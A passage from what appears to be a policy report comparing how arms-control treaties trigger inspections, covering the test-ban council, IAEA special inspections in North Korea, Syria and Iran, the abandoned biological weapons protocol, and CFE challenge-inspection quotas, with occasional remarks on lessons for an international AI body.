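The treaty provides for inspections to resolve this kind of uncertainty, as Floyd said. But only members can request one, and only once the treaty is in force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

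Even if the treaty had been in force, an inspection request would have been hard to draft. By the coordinates in Floyd's statement, the two events were about 59 kilometres apart, too far to fit into one inspection area, and China would not have had to accept two inspections at once. The Americans could have used their own data to choose a location, but they would have had to show those data to every member.

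The hypothetical vote also looks difficult to win. The Director-General would first have to give the council the monitoring system's data, which in this case were inconclusive. A government that wanted to stay out of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing could cite that uncertainty as a reason to abstain. Abstentions would help China here, though they would have helped the United States under a red-light rule. Thirty votes would be much easier to find after a large, unmistakable explosion, when an inspection would be less necessary.

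The thirty-vote requirement, which would have been useful in 1997, would therefore probably have hindered an inspection in this case. An inspection that finds nothing seems less harmful than leaving an accusation like this one unresolved, particularly when the accuser is thinking of resuming its own tests. Governments that fear repeated inspections of their test sites may well weigh those harms differently.

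The delay would also have made an inspection harder, because the accusation came more than five and a half years after the event, when any xenon and aftershocks were long gone. An inspection in 2026 would have depended on finding a cavity and drilling into it, and drilling requires the second vote.

### Ready to inspect, without the authority

The CTBTO is for now a preparatory commission. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* describes its main task as having the verification system working by the time the treaty takes effect. By February 2026 it had certified 307 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. It also trains inspectors, and has held full-scale field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, the latter lasting about five weeks. Such exercises can show whether a team can search a large area in the time allowed, but not whether thirty governments would vote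 for an inspection.

In February 2026 the treaty had 187 signatories and 178 ratifications but was still far from taking effect. It must be ratified by 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors or research programmes when the talks ended, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect by doing nothing, and until it takes effect there will be no council to vote on inspections.

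## The IAEA: special inspections in North Korea, Syria and Iran

In February 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided, without a vote, that inspectors urgently needed access to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. North Korea kept the sites closed and, fifteen days after the Board's decision, announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliged it to accept inspections.

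The chemical weapons council has never had to rule on a challenge inspection, and the test-ban council does not exist yet. The best evidence of what happens after a council approves access therefore comes from the IAEA, which is also the model for some proposals for an international AI body.

### How a special inspection starts

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The details are in safeguards agreements, which follow a model text that the IAEA calls INFCIRC/153. On routine inspections, inspectors keep to agreed points in declared facilities. A special inspection can take them to other places, including undeclared ones. Four paragraphs of the model text govern what happens:

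| Paragraph | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 73 | The IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate |
| 77 | The IAEA and the state must consult at once, and the IAEA may get extra access "in agreement with the State" |
| 18 | If the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take it without delay |
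| 19 | If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot rule out diversion to weapons, it may report this to the UN Security Council |

The Director General starts the process for a special inspection. Other states can give him intelligence, and any IAEA member can ask for a Board meeting on an urgent inspection matter, but members can't order an inspection the way members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. This spares other states from making a formal accusation and moves the political risk to the Director General, who works under the Board's authority and needs its support if the inspected state refuses.

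If the inspected state agrees, the Board does not have to vote. If the state refuses, the ordinary remedy is a discussion in the Board and then arbitration, and appointing the three arbitrators could alone take two months. Paragraph 18 lets the Board skip this process. When a state refuses, the system works like a green-light rule, because the refusal stands until the Board acts. But approval under the test ban would send inspectors, while under paragraph 18 the Board only tells the state that it must let them in.

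The duty to consult also removes most of the surprise from a special inspection. The state learns of the IAEA's interest while it can still argue about whether the visit is necessary, whereas a state facing a chemical weapons challenge inspection may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

The Board has 35 members and generally meets five times a year, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors*. It can meet at other times if a member or the Director General asks. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most decisions need only a majority of members present and voting, including a decision that access is essential and urgent. Abstentions therefore don't count as votes, and a tied motion fails.

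The IAEA Board needs 24 governors for a quorum. If exactly 24 attended, a demand for access would pass with one vote in favour and 23 abstentions. On the planned test-ban council, 22 abstentions would defeat a request. To stop a demand for access, IAEA governors have to cast at least as many votes against it as there are in favour, or 12 of them have to stay away so that the Board lacks a quorum. A suspected state with a seat on the Board can also vote, since the rules do not exclude it.

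### Complementary access under the Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can add to their safeguards agreement, gives inspectors another way to reach places not open to routine inspection. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997. It provides for complementary access, usually with 24 hours' notice, to any part of a nuclear site and to other places where inspectors want to take environmental samples. The Board does not vote on these visits, and the IAEA need not first conclude that the state's information is inadequate. The state can insist on managed access to protect its secrets.

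Complementary access is a much less dramatic request than a special inspection, but the Protocol binds only states that accept it. North Korea never accepted it, and Syria had not when the IAEA wanted to see more of its sites. Iran signed it in 2003 and has applied it voluntarily for two periods, but has never ratified it. In the hardest cases, the IAEA has had to rely on its older power to request special inspections, or on persuasion.

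### North Korea: plutonium and waste that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, which included a small amount of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in 1990, in a single run at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a plant in the Yongbyon nuclear centre.

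Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste left over from extracting it. If both had come from the same run, their composition should have matched. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix told the Security Council that they did not match, and compared them to two gloves from different pairs. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The analysis also suggested several runs instead of one, but inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

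A few kilograms of plutonium is no bigger than a fist, so inspectors had little hope of finding it. They had a better chance of finding the waste, since by Blix's figures extracting each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of it.

In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit a building near the laboratory. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later revealed a lower floor that landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed a second site covered with earth, where someone had erased the road and planted trees and shrubs. The site's layout resembled that of a nuclear waste site the IAEA knew in Iraq.

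The satellite pictures came from American intelligence, and North Korea objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party. It also said that both sites were military. The IAEA replied in its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's list, so it could not ignore information about where the missing waste might be. This is a stronger case than one based on intelligence alone, because the samples gave inspectors a reason to search the sites shown in the pictures.

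Blix first asked for an informal visit, because he thought North Korea would find it easier to accept than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never made at an undeclared site. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. By then North Korea had known of the IAEA's interest in the building for about five months and had hidden what it could of the second site, although it could not easily move the waste.

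### The Board approves access and North Korea refuses

The Board met in closed session later that month, and the Secretariat showed the governors the satellite pictures. On 25 February the Board decided that access to the two sites was essential and urgent, and asked Blix to report back within a month.

On 10 March North Korea replied that it could not consider receiving inspectors during Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise. Two days later it gave notice that it was withdrawing from the NPT. The withdrawal would not take effect for three months, so North Korea's safeguards agreement still applied. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March, again without a vote. Blix offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets while still letting inspectors take samples, but North Korea would not discuss a special inspection.

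On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against the resolution, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained, according to The Independent. China had let the two demands for access pass without insisting on a vote, but it opposed this step, which could lead to sanctions. This suggests that the earlier agreement was weaker than it appeared.

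The Security Council responded on 11 May with a resolution that called on North Korea to open the sites and reconsider its withdrawal. The United Nations record shows 13 votes in favour and none against, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The Independent reported that the sponsors had worded the text to avoid a Chinese veto. The Council did not mention sanctions in the resolution and said only that it would consider further action if necessary. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

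North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International. The two waste sites stayed closed to inspectors. In September, North Korea's minister for atomic energy told Blix that the IAEA "must not unilaterally insist on our acceptance of inspection only", according to a letter circulated by the United Nations.

A 1994 deal with the United States brought inspectors back to monitor a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. This access was valuable, but it didn't settle the original dispute. Almost a decade after the first demand, the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 list and reported "no tangible progress" on compliance. In February 2003 the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again, in a resolution reproduced by the Acronym Institute. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

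The Board's voting rule is hard to blame for this. The Board decided within 16 days of Blix's request, and no member tried to block the decision. A challenge inspection under a red-light rule would have begun sooner, but North Korean soldiers would still have controlled the team's access to the site.

### Syria: the special inspection that the IAEA never demanded

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States said the following April that it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other places that might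 have been connected to the site.

Syria's case seems to fit paragraph 73, since the information it provided was plainly inadequate and the IAEA wanted access to undeclared places. The United States raised the possibility of a special inspection, but neither Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, nor his successor Yukiya Amano demanded one.

Their caution is understandable. Syria had already demolished the main evidence and would probably have refused. A second open refusal, after North Korea's, would have made the special inspection power look even weaker. But holding back earned the IAEA no useful goodwill, and nearly three years after the first visit, Syria had still not allowed another.

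Amano instead reported in May 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to six, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The Board made this finding without first demanding the access that might have proved it. Without that access, Amano could say only "very likely", which gave governments that disliked the resolution a reason not to support it.

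Russia and China voted against the referral, and both could veto a Security Council response, as they later did over Syria's chemical weapons. The Council discussed the reactor but took no action.

Access improved more than a decade later. In 2024, after Director General Rafael Grossi had met President Assad in Damascus, inspectors took samples at three places that the IAEA suspected of links to Dair Alzour. Samples from one contained uranium particles. The government that replaced Assad let inspectors return to that site in June 2025 and promised full transparency about Syria's past nuclear work. The change of government helped, as it did with chemical weapons, but nuclear inspectors had already gained some access under Assad.

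### Iran: from undeclared sites to bombed ones

The dispute with Iran began over undeclared sites. In January 2020 the IAEA asked for complementary access to two sites where it suspected past nuclear work. Iran refused, although it was then voluntarily applying the Additional Protocol. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and by late August Iran had agreed to the visits. Questions about undeclared nuclear material at several places continued for years, but the dispute is now mostly about declared sites.

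They led to the Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, which found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked Iran first. The United States joined the attacks, which hit several nuclear sites over 12 days. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location.

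Iran responded to the attacks by suspending its cooperation with the IAEA. It has since allowed some inspections at undamaged sites, mainly the Bushehr power reactor, but none at the bombed facilities. Reports differ on the number of visits. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes periodic access, while JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) counts only one visit since the strikes, in September 2026.

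In June 2026 the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and access to its nuclear sites. Iran rejected the resolution as political and provocative, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative*, 2026). The Arms Control Association says the Board also found Iran in non-compliance that month, this time because of the missing access and information. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained.

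Each of these votes would have looked closer, or gone the other way, under a threshold that counts every seat:

| Board vote | For, against, abstaining | IAEA rule | Majority of all 35 (18 votes) | Two thirds of all 35 (24 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | Passes | Fails by 1 | Fails by 7 |
| Iran, June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Passes | Passes with 1 to spare | Fails by 5 |
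| Iran, September 2026 | 23, 3, 8 | Passes | Passes with 5 to spare | Fails by 1 |

Under the chemical weapons council's two-thirds rule, none of the three resolutions would have passed. The comparison is rough, because some abstainers might have voted differently if they had known their votes would decide the matter. Still, the IAEA's rule makes it easier for a council to act when many members would rather not choose a side, though it has been much less useful for getting inspectors into buildings.

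Russia and China opposed holding a Security Council meeting on Iran but lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak. They could not veto the meeting because it was a procedural question. They can still veto a substantive resolution, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act.

The Security Council did act after the IAEA Board reported Iran to it in 2006. It required Iran to halt some nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA, and when Iran did not comply, it imposed several rounds of sanctions. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, and they returned in 2025. Referral to the Council can therefore lead to action, depending on what Russia and China will tolerate at the time.

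### What inspectors could not verify in November 2026

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that IAEA inspectors worked in Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day before the June 2025 attacks. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons typically use. Since the attacks, the agency has not been able to check the location or condition of that stock or of more than eight tonnes of less enriched uranium.

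Grossi told member states in a confidential report of 13 November that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material. This is not evidence that Iran has diverted any, but it is the situation covered by paragraph 19 of the model agreement, under which the Board may go to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted.

A special inspection would add little at the bombed sites. Iran had declared Fordow, Natanz and the main facilities at Isfahan, and IAEA inspectors already had a right to visit them, but Iran's government is unwilling to honour that right during a war. A new war began in February 2026. The most intense fighting wound down in April, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging attacks in November.

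Iran argues that it cannot safely admit inspectors to damaged facilities and does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. In a joint statement to the Board in November, Iran, Russia and China said that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended, with credible assurances that they would not recur, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, but Iranian officials have taken the same position elsewhere.

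The safety problem is real, and the model agreement allows for it. If unusual circumstances require longer limits on access, paragraph 76 requires the state and the IAEA to promptly make arrangements that let inspectors still do their work. Iran could use this clause to ask for delays, escorts or visits to one building at a time. The clause is harder to read as permission to refuse all access until another government changes its foreign policy.

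Grossi has proposed a similar arrangement, in which small technical steps would lead back to normal inspections. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). By then Iran had ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", but it had not ruled out all cooperation.

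### Whether pressure from the Board brings access or ends it

Supporters of Board resolutions argue that a state will ignore its obligations if refusing has no consequences. After the September 2026 vote, the American ambassador, Wells Griffith III, said the resolution was needed to show that safeguards obligations "are not optional". The 2020 visits are the best evidence for this view, since Iran had refused access for months and agreed to it about ten weeks after the Board's resolution. The 2006 referral may also have helped in the long run, because it led to sanctions, and Iran accepted much broader inspections in 2015 partly in exchange for sanctions relief.

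Critics can point to more immediate losses. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT two weeks after the Board demanded access. When the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In November 2025 the Board demanded information and access without delay, and Iran ended an arrangement for resuming inspections that it had made with Grossi in Cairo two months earlier. After the September 2026 referral, Iranian officials said they would accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

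Timing alone does not prove that a resolution caused what followed. North Korea also blamed the Team Spirit exercise, and it may have decided in any case that it could not let inspectors see the waste. Iran ended the Cairo arrangement five months after it was bombed, and the bombing surely mattered at least as much as the resolution. The cases that reach the Board are also the ones in which quiet requests have failed, so a list of Board demands will make pressure look less effective than it is.

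Syria is a useful test of the critics' argument that formal demands provoke refusals, because the IAEA waited nearly three years there and never formally demanded a special inspection. Syria kept the inspectors out anyway. If provocation were the main reason for refusals, the IAEA's patience should have gained them some access.

On this evidence, pressure seems to work best when access would do the state little harm and the state wants something from the governments applying the pressure. Both conditions plausibly held for Iran in 2020, since the sites were old and Iran wanted other governments to resist an American attempt to restore UN sanctions. Neither held for North Korea in 1993, when samples from the waste sites could have exposed its hidden plutonium. For Iran in 2026, access also carries the risk that what inspectors learn will help somebody choose the next target.

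That fear has made a Board resolution more threatening than it was in 1993. Israel attacked Iran the day after the June 2025 vote. Al-Manar reports Iran's accusation that IAEA warnings preceded both rounds of attacks and helped the attackers justify them. The timing does not show that the resolution caused the first attack, which must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, but a government deciding whether to open its sites will notice it.

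In November 2026 the US State Department offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to assure Iran that his staff would protect confidential information. That assurance had limits, because the model agreement lets the IAEA pass specific findings to the Board, where the United States has a seat.

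## Biological weapons: the abandoned protocol and the Security Council route

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors and no organisation to check whether members comply. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Every member promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

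Article VI therefore sets a green-light rule, meaning that an investigation goes ahead only if the Security Council approves it. Approval requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto, as Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains. Seven governments can defeat a request by abstaining (15 − 9 + 1 = 7), and any of the five permanent members can defeat it alone, even when that member is the accused.

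### The protocol of 2001

Governments spent more than six years trying to fill this gap. According to the Acronym Institute, they had learned that some members were running secret weapons programmes, and in 1994 a special conference ordered talks on a protocol, an additional agreement for checking compliance with the Convention. The talks began in 1995. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, gave delegations a 210-page "composite text" with his own solution to every remaining dispute. Delegations still disagreed about how to start an investigation, according to *Chair's "Composite Text" for BWC Protocol Out* (Rissanen, 2001).

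The text provided for an organisation of about 250 staff with a 51-seat executive council, according to Brugger, in *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*. States would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and the staff would visit some of them at random. If one state suspected another of a violation, it could request one of two kinds of investigation:

| | Field investigation | Facility investigation |
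|---|---|---|
| What it examines | An area where someone may have used a biological weapon, or where a suspicious disease has broken out | A particular site that may be violating the Convention |
| Notice before the team arrives | At least 12 hours | At least 12 hours |
| Deadline for access | 48 hours after arrival | 108 hours after notification |
| Largest team | 30 people | 25 people |
| Longest stay without an extension | 30 days | 84 hours |

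The facility investigation was the closest equivalent to a chemical weapons challenge inspection and had the same 84-hour limit. However, it needed a council vote to go ahead, whereas a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it.

### Five requests and five thresholds

Earlier drafts of the protocol had contained two opposite proposals. One required a three-quarters vote of the council to stop an investigation, and the other required a three-quarters vote to approve it. On a council of 51, any 13 members could have protected an investigation under the first proposal or blocked it under the second.

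The drafts did not name the governments behind each proposal. But many of the most committed Western delegations took the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, according to a later account quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), and that model had a red light. A green light suited governments that feared harassment or the loss of secrets more than they feared an undetected violation. Tóth gave each side part of what it wanted, with a different rule for each kind of request:

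| Reason for the request | Rule | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected use on the requesting state's own territory | Red light, three quarters | 39 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Red light, two thirds | 34 to stop it |
| Suspected use on another state's territory | Red light, simple majority | 26 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Green light, simple majority | 26 to approve it |
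| Suspected facility | Green light, simple majority | 26 to approve it |

All five thresholds counted only members present and voting, according to *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), a clause-by-clause evaluation by three academic supporters of the protocol. The last three rows of the table are therefore much more alike than they look. Suppose 20 members want an investigation, 15 oppose it and 16 abstain. The investigation goes ahead under the red-light rule, because the motion to stop it gets only 15 of the 35 votes cast, and under the green-light rule, because the motion to approve it gets 20. With a simple majority of votes cast, the two rules give different results only when the vote is tied or the council doesn't vote at all.

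If approving an investigation had required a majority of all 51 members, the same 20 supporters would have been too few. They would also have been too few under the test ban treaty, whose council also has 51 seats but needs 30 votes in favour. Tóth's green light was therefore fairly easy for the accuser to obtain.

Even specialists could confuse the two rules. The Arms Control Association's *Correction* (2001) withdrew an earlier statement that an investigation of an outbreak in another country would go ahead unless a majority stopped it. Such an investigation in fact needed a majority in favour.

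### Why facilities were harder

A state that requests an investigation on its own territory mostly opens itself to scrutiny, so other governments have little reason to object. Investigating suspected use of biological weapons on another state's territory is more contentious, but an attack leaves victims and contaminated ground, so investigators can often learn what happened without entering a laboratory.

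Outbreaks are harder to handle because nearly all of them are natural. Under a strong red-light rule, a hostile neighbour could have used any epidemic as grounds for an investigation. Tóth's text also guarded against this by ruling out requests based only on media reports. Sverdlovsk shows the drawback of this extra caution most clearly. Anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed more than 60 people there in 1979, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Under Tóth's rules, an accuser would have had to win a vote to investigate either the outbreak or the laboratory.

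Biological facilities were especially hard to inspect. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters, and a biodefence laboratory may legally keep dangerous germs to study protection against them. Finding anthrax in a freezer would not show a violation unless investigators could also determine its purpose. To do that, they would have to read records and question staff, which could expose the information that companies and defence ministries most want to protect. A small culture is also much easier to destroy than a chemical stockpile, and a room can be sterilised in well under 108 hours.

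A field investigation could become a facility investigation if the evidence led to a particular site, but only after a new request and the normal approval. Investigators who traced an outbreak to a laboratory would have had to wait for the council to vote before investigating it.

### The American rejection

The Acronym Institute reported that most delegations welcomed Tóth's text as a basis for further talks, and that the session that discussed it ended on 11 May 2001 in a generally positive mood. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The group worked by consensus, so one government's refusal was enough to end the negotiation.

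Mahley argued that the protocol would do little to detect or deter violations. He also said it would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

He was largely right about detection. The organisation could make no more than 120 visits a year, including 60 to 90 to randomly chosen sites. The random visits would be to declared sites only, with 14 days' notice and no more than four visitors. The host would operate the cameras and decide how much the visitors saw. A team like that seems unlikely to have found a hidden weapons programme. The random visits were instead meant to make declarations more accurate and help the staff understand them. Pearson and colleagues claimed only that the protocol would build confidence over time.

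The facility investigation was meant for suspected violations, but there too the inspected state had the final say on access. It could use managed access, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and could even refuse to let the team take samples.

These clauses largely answer the second American objection. A government with the final say on access can keep investigators away from a biodefence secret, although it may look guilty for doing so. Defenders of the protocol saw a contradiction in the American case, because a system too weak to catch a cheat should also have been too weak to expose an honest laboratory's secrets.

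Both objections can be true, however. An honest host under political pressure may show far more than the rules require, while a cheating one uses every right it has to limit access. This would be a good reason to doubt that redrafting could have satisfied Washington, because giving investigators more access would have exposed more secrets, and protecting more secrets would have made cheating even harder to detect.

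The defenders' stronger argument compared the protocol with the Convention as it stood. A state planning a secret programme in 2001 faced no declarations, no visits and no investigation except through the Security Council. Under the protocol, it would have had to prepare a plausible account of its laboratories and risk an inspection if someone questioned that account. If it refused the inspection, other governments would at least have known where to direct their intelligence agencies. The size of the deterrent effect is unknown, but it would have been greater than the Convention's alone.

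American drug companies had opposed visits to plants that were not under suspicion, partly because a rival could profit from learning how a company grows a particular microbe. (AI companies would have a similar worry about inspectors in their data centres.) Tóth exempted certain production plants, including those making drugs and antibiotics, from random visits until at least the protocol's first review conference. This met part of the industry's objection, but it also made the American complaint about detection more accurate, because some of the exempt sites had the equipment most useful for a weapons programme.

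Technical objections may be only part of the explanation. The account quoted by Dando and Whitby calls the Chemical Weapons Convention "a second albatross" around the negotiators' necks, which suggests that the convention's inspection methods suited biology poorly. But it adds that senior leaders in the US government never made a protocol a priority. The protocol therefore had no senior American sponsor who might have argued that its weaknesses were worth accepting.

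### Russia's complaint of 2022

After the protocol failed, Article VI was the only formal way to demand an investigation of a suspected laboratory. Russia used it after invading Ukraine in February 2022, accusing Ukraine and the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Both denied it, and UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme, according to The New Arab's *Russia fails in UN Security Council bid for Ukraine, US bioweapons inquiry*.

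Russia first followed the consultation procedure. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note on 13 June asking it to answer questions about the laboratories, but the United States replied that the note contained no "actual questions". Members then held a formal consultative meeting in September. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) explains that the meeting was inconclusive because members could not agree on whether the allegations had merit.

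In October Russia took the complaint to the Security Council with a 310-page document and a draft resolution, the Daily Herald reported. The draft would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to report by 30 November, four weeks after the vote. It would have been the first investigation the Council had ordered under the Convention.

On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the draft, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained (United Nations, 2022). The draft was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Western delegations had virtually sabotaged the negotiations on the text (TASS, 2022).

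The ten governments that abstained did not necessarily think the accusation was false. India, one of the ten, stressed in *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2022) that members should handle such matters through the Convention's own provisions and through consultation. Others may have wanted to avoid a quarrel between nuclear powers. But Russia had months to make its case, and its 310 pages did not persuade any of the ten to support even an inquiry. On the public evidence, the request was weak and the Council was right to turn it down, so a failed vote does not always mean that verification has failed.

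The same positions would have produced a different result under the chemical weapons rule:

| Rule applied to the 15 members' positions | Result |
|---|---|
| Article VI: nine votes in favour and no veto | No investigation |
| Tóth's facility rule: more votes for than against | No investigation |
| Chemical weapons rule: three quarters of all members (12) to stop it | The investigation goes ahead |

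A red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, protects baseless requests as well as sound ones. The chemical weapons council may stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only if enough members vote to do so. Under that rule, the opponents in this case would have needed 12 votes. They had three, and one of those came from the United States, which could not have voted because it was one of the accused. If governments abstain on accusations they doubt, a high threshold for stopping inspections lets the accuser force an inspection almost at will.

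Whether that matters depends largely on who investigates. Russia proposed a commission of governments that would have included both itself, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused. Its members would probably have issued rival reports whatever they found. Professional inspectors chosen by an independent director could have visited the laboratories and perhaps cleared Ukraine, although sending them into a country at war would have been dangerous. A baseless request does less harm when the investigators are competent and neutral, so a treaty with a good inspectorate can screen requests less strictly.

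Tóth's text also allowed the council to suspend a state's right to request investigations, or its right to sit on the council, if the council concluded from the final report that the state had abused its right to request one. This might deter a government that expects to need investigations later, but a government already at war with the state it accuses has less to lose and may get most of what it wants from the publicity.

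Article VI is weak because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation of a complaint against itself. The Council rejected Russia's weak case in 2022, but the United States could have vetoed the investigation even if the evidence had been good and the other 14 members had voted in favour. Russia could do the same to a complaint against itself.

### The working group

At a review conference in December 2022, members set up a working group on strengthening the Convention and put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. In December 2025 the group failed to complete its final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The group met again in February 2026 and made modest progress.

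Its ninth session ended on 21 August 2026 with only a procedural report. By then delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That level of agreement does not guarantee a final agreement. In early 2001, Tóth's compromise proposals already covered more than 85% of the protocol, but the negotiation ended a few months later.

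The agreed passages on verification mostly list topics that future discussions might cover, and do not create inspectors or a voting rule for sending them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session, on 7–11 December 2026, leaves it five working days to finish before its mandate expires.

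## Treaties with no council: inspections between states in Europe and between Washington and Moscow

Under the main agreements on European armies and on American and Russian nuclear missiles, one state can inspect another without a vote. It notifies the other state and sends its own inspectors, and no third government can stop them. By contrast, Russia needed nine votes on the Security Council to have Ukraine's laboratories investigated.

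Governments still wanted protection against a rival that might send inspectors every week, so they agreed on quotas, which limit how many inspections a state must accept in a given period. (One draft AI treaty also has an annual cap.) A quota limits abuse without a council having to judge each request. The accuser doesn't need permission, but it has a fixed number of inspections, and any it uses for harassment are no longer available. Once the quota is used up, though, even a state with solid evidence has to wait, and a cheat who keeps count knows that no more inspections can come until the next period.

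### Looking for tanks

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and combat helicopters. Its *Protocol on Inspection* allows inspections of declared sites, where a state has said it keeps such weapons, and challenge inspections elsewhere. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the treaty explains that quotas limit both types, but that a state can refuse only challenge inspections. A challenge inspection covers a "specified area" of up to 65 square kilometres and no more than 16 kilometres across.

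The declared-site quota is a percentage of the units, depots and other places where a state holds limited weapons. The challenge quota is a percentage of that quota. A state with 200 such units and places, and no foreign forces on its territory, would owe the following:

| Period | Inspections it must accept | How many of these can be challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 40 (20%) | 6 (15% of 40) |
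| Each of the next three years | 20 (10%) | 3 (15% of 20) |
| Following 120 days | 40 (20%) | 6 (15% of 40) |
| Each year after that | 30 (15%) | 6 (up to 23% of 30) |

Every challenge inspection also uses up a declared-site inspection, so a government that requests one gives up a visit that the other side could not have refused. No state may use more than half of another's yearly quota. Each state with territory in the treaty's zone, however small its army, must accept at least one challenge inspection a year, subject to its right to refuse.

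The inspecting state gives at least 36 hours' notice before its team arrives, but it does not have to say where the team will go. A challenge inspection must use the nearest suitable point of entry, so the inspected state can infer the region. The team names the area between one and 16 hours after arriving. The inspected state then has two hours to accept or refuse, and if it accepts, it normally has nine hours to take the team to the area. Inspectors therefore normally reach the area within 11 hours of the state learning its location. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can have five days before inspectors get inside an undeclared site.

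An inspection notice need not include evidence or a reason. A government can therefore check a suspicion without stating it, which avoids much of the political damage that may have discouraged challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Up to nine inspectors can spend 24 hours in the area. The inspected state may keep them out of any room whose doors are all two metres wide or less. This protects offices and laboratories and does little to weaken the inspection, because a tank would not fit through the doors. If the escorts delay access to part of the area for more than four hours, the team can cancel the inspection.

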